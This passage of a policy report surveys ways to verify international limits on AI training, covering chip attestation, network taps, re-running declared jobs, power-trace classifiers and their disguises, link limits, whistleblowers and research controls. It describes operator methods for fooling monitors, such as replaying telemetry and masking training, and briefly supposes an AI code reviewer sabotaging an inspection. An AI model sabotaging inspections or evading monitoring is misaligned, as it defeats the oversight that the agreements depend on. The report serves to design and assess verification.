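Between rival states, however, the state being checked also owns the chip. If it extracted the secret key, it could forge the statements, as it could with chips that report their location. The other side also has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update can't repair a flaw built into the silicon, so insecure chips might have to be replaced. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the tamper-resistant monitoring firmware that such a system needs doesn't exist yet.

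Today's chips have performance counters that report measurements such as temperature, memory use and power draw. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second. This doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas the diagnostic tool used in an earlier proposal added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. Their classifier recognised training with about 98% accuracy, but detection fell to 43% against the most effective method of disguising it (recounted in Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). An operator may not need to disguise training at all, because it controls the software that reports the counters and could replay old readings.

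An alternative is to attach a secure second processor to each chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory for later comparison with the declared work. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026 still describes it as a proposal. The company Lucid Computing has begun an 18-month project in Europe to combine attestation with signed power readings and network controls, and check them all against a signed list of jobs. Its announcement, *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, cites a review that ranks testing against determined attackers among the least developed parts of the field.

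### Reading the traffic

A network tap copies the data that pass through a cable without interrupting them. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that what inspectors can learn from a tap depends on where it is. Taps at the outer edge of a data centre capture users' questions, the model's answers and the operator's instructions. Taps on the storage network show which data and weights the chips load and save. Taps between the chips capture the intermediate results of the calculation, including the corrections to the weights that chips exchange during training.

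Taps at the data centre's boundary cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs, because relatively little data crosses there. Cankaya estimates 0.2% to 1.5% for taps on the optical cables inside, where inspectors would probably have to sample the traffic because there is too much to capture in full. Optical cables are comparatively easy to tap because a passive splitter can divert some of the light. Tapping the short copper cables within a rack requires active electronics, which would take at least a year to bring to production.

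Inspectors would receive only hashes of the traffic, to protect the operator's secrets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the originals and must produce any that inspectors later request. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would hash all traffic entering or leaving a site. It also rewrites unused fields and evens out the timing of messages, because either could carry hidden information. Each side watches the other's processors through optical splitters, so neither has to trust a chip that the other made.

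The gateway is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers, however, have built devices that clean traffic at that higher speed. Two companies, Ulyssean and Amodo, have prototyped physical taps.

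The gateway is meant only to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the site, and some could still get through. A model's answers can vary slightly for innocent reasons, so an operator could hide information in the variation. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, an operator with a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A violator might also keep the model on site, use it there and send out only brief conclusions. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want inspectors to monitor the internal network as well and to account for how the chips' time is used.

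### Running the work again

A hash proves that a record hasn't changed since inspectors received the hash, but the record may have been false from the start. Inspectors can check for this by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs. The operator loads the original code, weights and inputs into a separate guarded cluster, and inspectors compare the results with the record. For a training run, they could start from one saved copy of the weights and check that training on the declared data produces the next saved copy.

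They don't need to repeat much. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 samples, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip site reports a training run of 10^24 FLOP as serving customers. If every record covers the same amount of computation, 0.06% of the year's records are false, and inspectors need about 4,700 samples for a 95% chance of including one. A run of 10^27 FLOP would account for 63% of the year's records, so three samples would give about the same chance.

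Sampling can therefore catch violations far too small for accounting to reveal, but only if the operator declares the computation under a false description. A violator who expects sampling will leave the run out of the declarations, making it part of the unexplained 5%. Inspectors need accounting to limit how much computation can go undeclared, and sampling to check that the declarations are true. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, sampling would work well on declared computation, but undeclared computation would still be a serious problem.

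Re-running a computation also has to give the same answer. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result and sometimes the word a model chooses. With identical hardware, software and grouping of requests, many systems already reproduce their outputs exactly. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for its V4 model whose results don't depend on how requests are grouped, with minimal loss of speed. Inspectors would have to require operators to log the hardware, software and grouping they used.

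Finding a cluster that both sides trust is harder, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it "a tall order". Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the machines to steal secrets or falsify the comparison. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system meant to avoid the need for trusted chips. The re-running would happen in a facility with no outside connection, and several machines of different origin would repeat the security-critical steps so that the parties could compare the results. Cankaya wants the system to use parts that companies already sell, so that states could install it within weeks or months. Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole system, and Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem how to detect code and data made to fool a partial re-run.

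### Power meters and current probes

All computation uses electricity, which inspectors can measure with their own equipment, without relying on the operator's chips or software. These measurements could in principle show how much computation took place, what kind it was, or both.

It is surprisingly poor at measuring how much. Kimpson and colleagues divide the energy a chip uses into three parts:

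energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Hidden operations are hard to detect from a chip's energy use because the energy per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100 chip, an operation in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. The lowest-energy 8-bit operation added about 0.51 picojoules. An energy reading that fits 100 declared operations at the top of the 16-bit range therefore also fits 100 at the bottom plus more than 200 hidden 8-bit operations, if the chip has time to run them.

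Inspectors with only an energy meter and a check of the declared number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's peak capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format than declared work. This is a theoretical maximum, but in a trial the researchers hid 41% without changing the total energy. The maximum would fall to 34% if inspectors could re-run the declared work to measure its energy use, and to 5.9% if they also assumed that the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations in the experiment and that the chip is never cold and idle. But re-running helps only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, and no independent way to measure it is ready for use.

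If the 5.9% applied to the whole 100,000-chip site, it would leave room for about 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for 190 runs of 10^24 FLOP or a fifth of a run of 10^27. But the experiments measured individual chips, and Kimpson and colleagues don't know how to extend the calculation to a data centre, where an operator can distribute work among many chips.

Meters are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training is a dip in power use when the chip updates the model's weights. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed training by 28%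 to 69%, and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on examples of the others. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

Inspectors can learn what permitted work looks like and investigate anything else, rather than learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of such a monitor on one H200. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip at the 100,000-chip site behaved the same way, inspectors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day. They would probably have to ignore single alarms and look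 for many chips that change behaviour together.

The method also depends on a recording that contains only the permitted work. If the operator trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors can test the monitor by running training of their own, but Kimpson found a case in which the monitor would have passed such a test and still missed the hidden run.

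*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter for a whole facility, since putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. Chips that train together calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught 87% of the disguised runs, and in a small experiment the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

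The simulated training run accounts for 90% of the AI load behind the meter. The result is therefore informative about a site that secretly switches from inference to training, but much less so about one that trains on 5% of its chips. This makes the method better suited to a high limit than a low one, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the whole 100,000-chip site for more than seven months, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy it for less than six hours. The method still has to be tested on a real data centre, where some ordinary work has a rhythm similar to that of training.

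### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by keeping the links between groups of chips slow, so they would have less to detect. When thousands of chips train a model together, groups of them process different data and then have to combine their updates to the weights, thousands of times. Slow links would make such a run extremely slow. They would barely affect inference, because each group serving customers can run its own copy of the model and exchange almost no data with the others. This is the idea behind the "fixed sets" that Baker and colleagues mention.

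*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more data a group of chips must send and receive when training a model than when answering questions with it. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of corrections to the weights is about 1.3 terabytes, which each group must both send and receive. If a training step takes ten seconds, that is roughly 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips that answers questions with the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for the text.

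Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a small prototype with four A100s in two machines. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the machines, and inference sent about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of 700 kilobytes. A training method designed to communicate less often cut total traffic a hundredfold, but its bursts were still easy to recognise. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so inspectors would need to allow for that. The prototype runs entirely in software on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". Amodo has prototyped a version that uses separate network processors.

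The limit has no effect on training within a group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a group of 128 chips as an example. With H100s, such a group would need about 500 years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but six months for one of 10^24. The 100,000-chip site would contain about 780 of these groups. To enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, negotiators would have to make the groups much smaller, and the largest models might then not fit on them even for inference.

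Chips that can only do inference would be a more permanent solution. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still find a way to train on them. Manufacturers would have to design new chips specifically to prevent training.

### When training consists mostly of inference

Link limits and power signatures work best against pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what earned high grades. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computation. Separate groups of chips can produce them with little communication, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether link limits would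 prevent this kind of training. In a power recording, it may look like ordinary inference with occasional short updates. Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with a similar disguise, which mixed a little training with a lot of inference.

How inspectors count reinforcement learning can change the measured size of a training run several times over. Suppose a developer spends 10^27 FLOP on reinforcement learning, and 80% of it goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. If only the weight updates count, the run is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of a 10^27 limit. If the attempts count too, inspectors have to separate them from answers to customers, which the same model may produce on the same chips.

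Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, creates the same difficulty, but a company could train on it months after generating it or sell it to someone else.

It may help to track where output goes, because answers to customers leave the site, whereas attempts and synthetic data go to storage or to the training chips. With taps at the site's outer edge and on its storage network, inspectors could compare the two amounts and ask about an inference site that keeps most of its output. A laboratory whose own engineers use its models heavily would also keep a lot of output, so inspectors could use the amounts only to decide where to look. They could also look for the same hash in the output of one job and the training data of another. This would fail if the developer edited the text in between, and inspectors would then have to compare the originals in a guarded facility.

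### The task under each rule

Under a total ban, inspectors have to show that inference sites did no frontier training. They can slow the network links, record normal service and treat any sustained activity that looks like training as suspicious, because these measures would not obstruct any lawful frontier run by the operator. But smaller training runs remain lawful and would cause false alarms. The agreement could confine them to designated sites, where inspectors would measure each run. The joint laboratory's sites need the same kind of measurement, because training is expected there and detecting it would not reveal whether a member state was using some of the chips for its own run.

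Under a run-size cap, inspectors must show that separately declared runs are not parts of a larger one. Suppose a company declares three runs of 4 × 10^26 FLOP under a limit of 10^27. If each later run starts from the weights the previous one produced, the final model has received 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors could require a hash of the weights at the start and end of every run, and add up the computation of runs where the final hash of one matches the starting hash of another. A small change to the weights between runs would break the match, so inspectors would also have to re-run the beginning of some runs to check where the starting weights came from. These checks would still not detect a model that was trained on another model's answers.

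Under a cap, slow links can't be used at a site that may lawfully train, and a power meter would detect training without showing whether the run exceeded the cap. Inspectors would depend on taps and re-running, which are further from practical use. At known sites, a ban is therefore easier to check than a cap at the same level, provided that the agreement keeps training and inference apart.

A reporting rule requires the declarations to be true. Inspectors can re-run samples of the declared work and use accounting to limit how much the operator can leave out. If a company declares a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP as 2 × 10^27, its rivals still know that a very large run took place. Precision matters more just below the reporting threshold, where a company could avoid reporting altogether by dividing one run into several. For those runs, inspectors would have to trace the weights from one to the next,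 as they would under a cap.

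## Evidence from staff, intelligence services and research controls

Much of the equipment for monitoring declared chips is still in development, but people can report a breach as soon as an agreement enters into force. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle reveal any kind of breach. All three are cheap and have long been used. Nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and watches them closely.

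### Who would know

Baker and colleagues list the people who would have information about each type of breach.

| Breach | AI staff | Others |
|---|---|---|
| False declaration | Researchers and engineers on the declared job; anyone who deceives the monitoring equipment | Officials and managers who order or coordinate the breach |
| Hidden use at a known site | Researchers and engineers on the hidden job, or on a lawful job altered to conceal it; anyone who deceives the equipment | Officials and managers; staff who run the cluster |
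| Secret site | The same as for hidden use | Officials and managers; builders, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips and energy; the people who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

A secret site has the most witnesses, though many see only a small part of it. An electrician may know that a warehouse has the wiring of a data centre but not what its computers do. Knowing about the wiring is enough if the agreement requires owners to declare every large cluster.

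A false declaration has fewer witnesses, and they can recognise it only if they know what their employer declared. Violations are easier to recognise under a total ban, because an engineer outside the joint laboratory who helps to train a frontier model knows that the work is unlawful. Under a run-size cap, the same engineer might work on a run that looks lawful without knowing that it continues an earlier one and takes the total over the limit. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees read the declarations about their own work, on a computer that both sides guard but whose screen neither side can see.

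### Whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases chosen at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least 87% appeared to act partly for moral reasons, while money played a part in 27% of cases. The sample includes only people who spoke up and became well known, so it can't show how many others kept quiet. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, which makes them a poor guide to secret projects in authoritarian states.

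Reports may also come too late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but half of them reported it first to someone inside their own organisation. A training run can finish in 100 days, so inspectors would need somebody to report the site while it was still under construction.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid states to dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison whistleblowers. It would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting, and provide asylum for them and their families. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the international agreement. The draft includes no rewards, because they might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Beri and Baker do recommend rewards, perhaps 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission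 offers. But a state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so the money would probably have to come from a separate fund.

A state might also stop reports from reaching anyone. Encrypted messages don't protect employees whose computers the state controls. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send all relevant staff to a nearby office that inspectors guard, for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had spoken. This could work for an AI laboratory, but not for the chip manufacturer TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which have about 100,000 employees each. Employers might send impostors, but inspectors could compare names with published research and check that people know what their jobs require.

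Rewards and asylum also give people a reason to invent breaches. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the allegation. An unconfirmed report would prompt questions and perhaps a closer look at the site or staff concerned before anyone considered a penalty.

The joint laboratory's own staff would need protection too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a US government office's view that it is "untested" whether American law protects employees who use official channels for dissent. It also cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of requiring a "substantial and specific danger". This standard would suit AI, where the danger is often uncertain, but it would protect more people who turn out to be mistaken.

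### Interviews and intelligence services

Interviews can reveal a breach that nobody meant to disclose. Inspectors might ask several engineers separately what a cluster did last month and compare their answers with the declaration. This works best at declared sites, where inspectors know who the staff are. A state will not list the staff of a secret site, but inspectors can track leading researchers and ask about any whose current work is unclear.

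*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that interviews could be ready in less than a year and recommends neutral locations and guarantees of safety. Scher and colleagues would allow the researcher's home state to oversee the interview. Oversight would guard against bullying or spying by the inspectors, but few people would accuse their own government while its representative listened. An observer who could see the room but not hear the conversation might be a reasonable compromise.

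Researchers disagree about lie detectors. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the MIRI draft's lead author, Aaron Scher, suggests funding better ones. He thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, although scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

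Intelligence services can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation. They can intercept the messages of officials who order a breach, trace payments to the suppliers of a secret site, and recruit informants among the staff of a known one. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations, including Iran's undeclared enrichment of uranium, from national intelligence services. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

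States may find it hard to trust another state's intelligence. A service that reveals how it learned of a breach may lose its source, but if it keeps the source secret, other states can't rule out that the claim is mistaken or made up. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weaker services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. This would be less reassuring in Forethought's American-led monopoly design, where China isn't a founding member.

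### The number of people who know

Suppose each insider has a chance p of exposing a breach in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know about it, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1%, a project of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of exposure, and a project of 100 has about 10%. Over a training run of 100 days, the chances fall to 56% and 3%.

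The 0.1% is an assumption, and it may be too high. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the rate from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 0.0004% to 0.025% per person per year, which would give the project of 3,000 people a 1% to 53% chance of exposure in a year.

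Grimes meant these estimates as lower bounds. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders, and if only a tenth of them knew, the rate would be ten times higher. But all three secrets were exposed, and leaving out secrets that never were overstates how often insiders leak.

Independence is even more doubtful. Colleagues on a secret project go through the same vetting, live under the same surveillance and hear the same justification, so they may all stay silent for the same reason. If half of all such projects had security so good that nobody ever talked, and each person in the other half had a 0.2% chance of exposing the project, the average chance per person would still be 0.1%. But the chance of exposing a project of 3,000 people would fall from 95% to 50%. For a project of 100 people, it would stay at about 9%. A state can also divide the work so that few people understand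 its purpose. If only 300 of the 3,000 understand it, the chance of exposure is about 26% even with full independence.

The number of people a violator needs depends on the legal threshold. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most of the people who built and supplied the data centres. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP, using about 230,000 chips, could easily involve thousands of people. The paper on DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, lists 199 authors, and a group that copied published methods would need fewer people. A run of 10^24 FLOP also needs few people to maintain its equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container and that smaller facilities employ fewer people. A low threshold therefore weakens the evidence from insiders in the same cases where satellites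 and power records are no longer useful.

### Why a lasting ban may need limits on research

A limit on training computation alone might not remain effective for the decades that MIRI's halt could last. If algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at once. A different approach to AI might need little computation from the start.

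Lowering the threshold may be enough for some time under a cap designed for coexistence. The parties accept that AI will keep advancing, and their laboratories still work at the frontier, so they can see how far methods have improved. An agreement meant to keep an ability out of reach permanently must also slow research, or its threshold will eventually fall below what inspectors can detect.

The MIRI draft restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities. In a monopoly design, employees who left the joint laboratory would take knowledge of the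 forbidden methods with them.

### How inspectors might check research

Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce such limits, without deciding which research to ban. For secret projects, he relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence services. He also suggests sting operations, in which inspectors pose as recruiters for an illegal project, and search warrants, since researchers tend to write down their ideas and results.

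Organisations with the skills to break the rules would have to declare themselves and accept closer monitoring. An AI system could check their code and experiment logs for prohibited work and report to inspectors only whether it had found any. Full-time auditors could work on the premises, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Employees from different divisions could also sign statements that no banned research was under way. Scher expects these statements to be cheap but useless against a highly competent adversary.

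One of his most promising proposals uses the large clusters that inspectors already monitor. A secret group might invent a better training method on a few hidden chips, but it would want far more computing power to exploit it. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run at declared sites, they could ask where any unfamiliar method came from. Under a monopoly, it might have come from banned research or a leak from the joint laboratory. The check fails if the group has a secret site large enough for the final run.

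Scher thinks states could introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements without much preparation. Most checks on how chips are used need more research, and an AI code reviewer might miss a disguised violation or sabotage the inspection. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily states could verify the restrictions as a whole.

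### Small traces and scientific freedom

One difficulty is that research on algorithms needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep unregistered under the MIRI draft could perform that many operations in a day and a half.

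Scher replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to advance the frontier eventually has to run larger, more visible tests. Researchers are also easier to find than experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred are critical. States could offer such researchers other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

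A legal ban would also discourage people whom inspectors never find. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to 10% would reduce a threefold yearly improvement to one of about 12%. A task that needs 230 chips today would then take about 24 years to fit on 16 chips, instead of 2.4 years. But the most determined researchers would be the most likely to continue, and they might contribute more to progress than their share of the earlier effort suggests.

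The objection that research controls limit scientific freedom is harder to answer. States would restrict what people may study, publish and teach, and Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make a halt last. They point to American law, which since 1946 has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, and to the biologists who agreed at Asilomar in 1975 to avoid certain dangerous genetic experiments.

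These precedents are weaker than they look. American courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the case that might have decided it. The biologists set their own limits. AI methods have far more civilian uses than bomb designs, and a better way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one. The MIRI draft lets officials change which research is banned as AI changes, so a researcher could start a lawful project and find it banned a year later. Automated review and international oversight would reduce the intrusion, but whether the remaining burden is acceptable depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks unrestricted research would be.

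### Fewer human witnesses

AI systems already do some of the work of AI researchers, and each researcher they replace is one fewer possible witness. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 people in the earlier example are researchers, and AI replaces all but 50 of them. If each person has a 0.1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the yearly chance of exposure falls only from 95% to 87%, because the builders, suppliers and managers remain. If AI reduces a small research group from 100 people to 10, the chance falls from about 10% to 1%. Automation therefore weakens this evidence most when the legal threshold is low or the agreement restricts research.

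Scher adds that once models can do AI research well, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of such a model. He would try to stop developers from training or releasing models with this ability, and would allow only approved models to run on monitored chips. Neither measure would help against a state that already had a capable model and hidden chips to run it on.

States could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could reasonably monitor people. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse unlawful tasks and report them. A violator could have this behaviour removed, but the person who removed it could become a whistleblower.

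## Deciding how many missed violations and false alarms to accept

Inspectors can make two kinds of error when they rely on chip counts, meters or witnesses. They can fail to find a real breach (a missed violation, or false negative), or see evidence of a breach that never happened (a false alarm, or false positive). Negotiators have to decide how many of each to accept, because inspectors with a given set of tools can usually reduce one only by increasing the other.

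Inspectors who count a state's chips must choose how large a shortfall justifies an alarm. Suppose an honest state's apparent shortfall is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 50,000 chips, so about two-thirds of counts are within 50,000 of the true number. For a state that has hidden 150,000 chips, the apparent shortfall has the same spread but is centered on 150,000.

| Apparent shortfall that triggers an alarm | Chance of a false alarm about an honest state | Chance of missing the violator |
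|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | 16% | 2% |
| 75,000 chips | 7% | 7% |
| 100,000 chips | 2% | 16% |
| 150,000 chips | 0.1% | 50% |

Only better evidence can reduce missed violations and false alarms at once. If improved records halved the standard deviation to 25,000 chips, an alarm threshold of 75,000 would produce each error about 0.1% of the time. An agreement has to specify both rates, because inspectors who only had to meet a detection target could do so by raising the alarm about every country.

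### When cheating does not pay

How high the detection rate must be depends on what a violator stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from a breach that nobody sees, L the loss if inspectors catch it, and p the probability that they do. A state that complies gains and loses nothing. On average, a state that cheats gets

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating does not pay if this is below zero, which means that

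p > G / (G + L)

If a country would gain as much from an undetected breach as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch more than 50% of breaches to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90%.

The formula assumes that a violator who is caught loses the gain. If inspectors discover the run only after it finishes, and the violator keeps the model, the violator gains G for certain and loses L with probability p. Deterrence then requires p > G/L, and no detection rate is high enough if the gain is larger than the loss. A moderately reliable check that works within weeks may therefore deter more than a highly reliable one that takes a year.

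Punishing states over false alarms also weakens deterrence, because honest states that may be punished anyway have less to lose by cheating. If an honest state has a probability a of being wrongly punished with the full loss L, the required detection rate rises to (G + aL)/(G + L). When the gain G equals the loss L and a is 10%, the required rate rises from 50% to 55%.

Nobody can measure G and L for a frontier model, and a government deciding whether to cheat will act on its own guess at p, which may be too low. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", although the agency expects better detection to deter more. The condition still shows which assumptions a proposed detection rate depends on.

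Inspection also has purposes besides deterrence. *Arms Inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) adds that detecting a violation gives its victims a chance to respond, and that a good system reassures states that others are complying. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors then report nothing. That chance falls to about 1% if the inspectors catch 90% of violations, but only to about 5% if they catch 50%.

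### Does one missed run defeat a monopoly?

A monopoly arguably needs a higher detection rate than a cap. One missed training run gives somebody outside the joint laboratory a frontier model, which the monopoly was meant to prevent. Under a cap, laboratories already train close to the limit, so a missed violation only moves one of them further ahead.

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, a laboratory that exceeds its cap by 20% gets a model about two months before it could have lawfully trained an equally able one. If it uses twice the computation its cap allows, it gains about eight months. If a monopoly forbade everything above 10^25 FLOP, a violator who trained at 10^27 FLOP would be about four years ahead of everyone who had complied.

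But this is because the limit is low. Under a monopoly that limits outsiders to 10^27 FLOP, a violator would gain the same lead over other outsiders as it would under a cap at that level. The joint laboratory's larger runs would probably keep it ahead of the violator. One missed run therefore defeats the monopoly if its purpose is to keep a dangerous ability out of other hands, but not necessarily if its purpose is to keep the joint laboratory ahead.

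The penalty may also be larger under a monopoly. In Forethought's design, a violator could lose its share of the profits and its access to AI-related trade, while a laboratory caught exceeding a cap might still be able to sell its lawful models. If the gain is nine times the loss, doubling the loss lowers the required detection rate from 90% to 82%.

Inspectors are more likely to catch a violator that has to break the rules repeatedly. A laboratory that wants to stay ahead under a cap has to keep exceeding it, whereas a state that wants one dangerous model can stop after one run. If inspectors have a 30% chance of catching each run, they have a 76% chance of catching at least one of four.

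This changes if a small lead proves decisive, for instance because a slightly better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Suppose a government values an ordinary lead as much as it would lose if caught, and a decisive lead 100 times as much. If it is sure the lead will be ordinary, a detection rate above 50% deters it. If it sees a 1% chance that the lead will be decisive, the required rate rises to 67%, and at a 10% chance it rises to 92%. A cap can therefore tolerate more missed violations than a ban only if governments are fairly confident that small leads fade.

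### Several checks and a violator who can choose

Inspectors can reach a high detection rate by combining weaker checks. If three independent checks have a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of detecting a breach, the probability that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so at least one detects it 79% of the time. Baker and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they propose six largely independent layers of verification.

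The 79% applies only to a violator that must get past all three checks, and a state that cheats will pick the easiest route. In this example, the 50% check is a chip count, the 40% check is a set of network taps and the 30% check is a whistleblower programme.

| Violator's route | Checks it must get past | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No way around any check | Chip count, taps, whistleblowers | 79% |
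| Hidden site with undeclared chips | Chip count, whistleblowers | 65% |
| Disguised run at a declared site | Taps, whistleblowers | 58% |
| Disguised run by a small, loyal team | Taps | 40% |

A well-informed violator chooses the last route because it is the easiest, so the agreement has a 40% chance of catching the violation. Improving the chip count from 50% to 90% would not change that. Improving the taps from 40% to 60% would raise the chance on the easiest route to 60%. Inspectors should therefore spend their next dollar on the easiest route, even if the same money would improve another check more.

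In 1962, an American government panel reached a similar conclusion about sampling. Its *Report of the Inspection Study Group* recommends saving on inspectors by concentrating on the few components or stages essential to a weapon. But it insists that inspectors should choose this focus themselves and keep the right to look elsewhere, because a state could always find a way around a restriction written into the agreement.

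Combining checks also combines their false alarms. If each of the three has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest site has about a 3% chance of setting off at least one. Inspectors could act only when at least two checks raise an alarm. That would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.03%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a violator who faces all three checks from 79% to 35%.

### A hundred and twenty false alarms a year

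A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but inspectors apply it to a great many honest sites. Suppose they test 1,000 sites every month. That makes 12,000 tests a year and about 120 false alarms. One of the sites is cheating, and the tests have a 90% chance of catching it during the year, which adds an average of 0.9 true alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

0.9 / (0.9 + 120) = 0.7%

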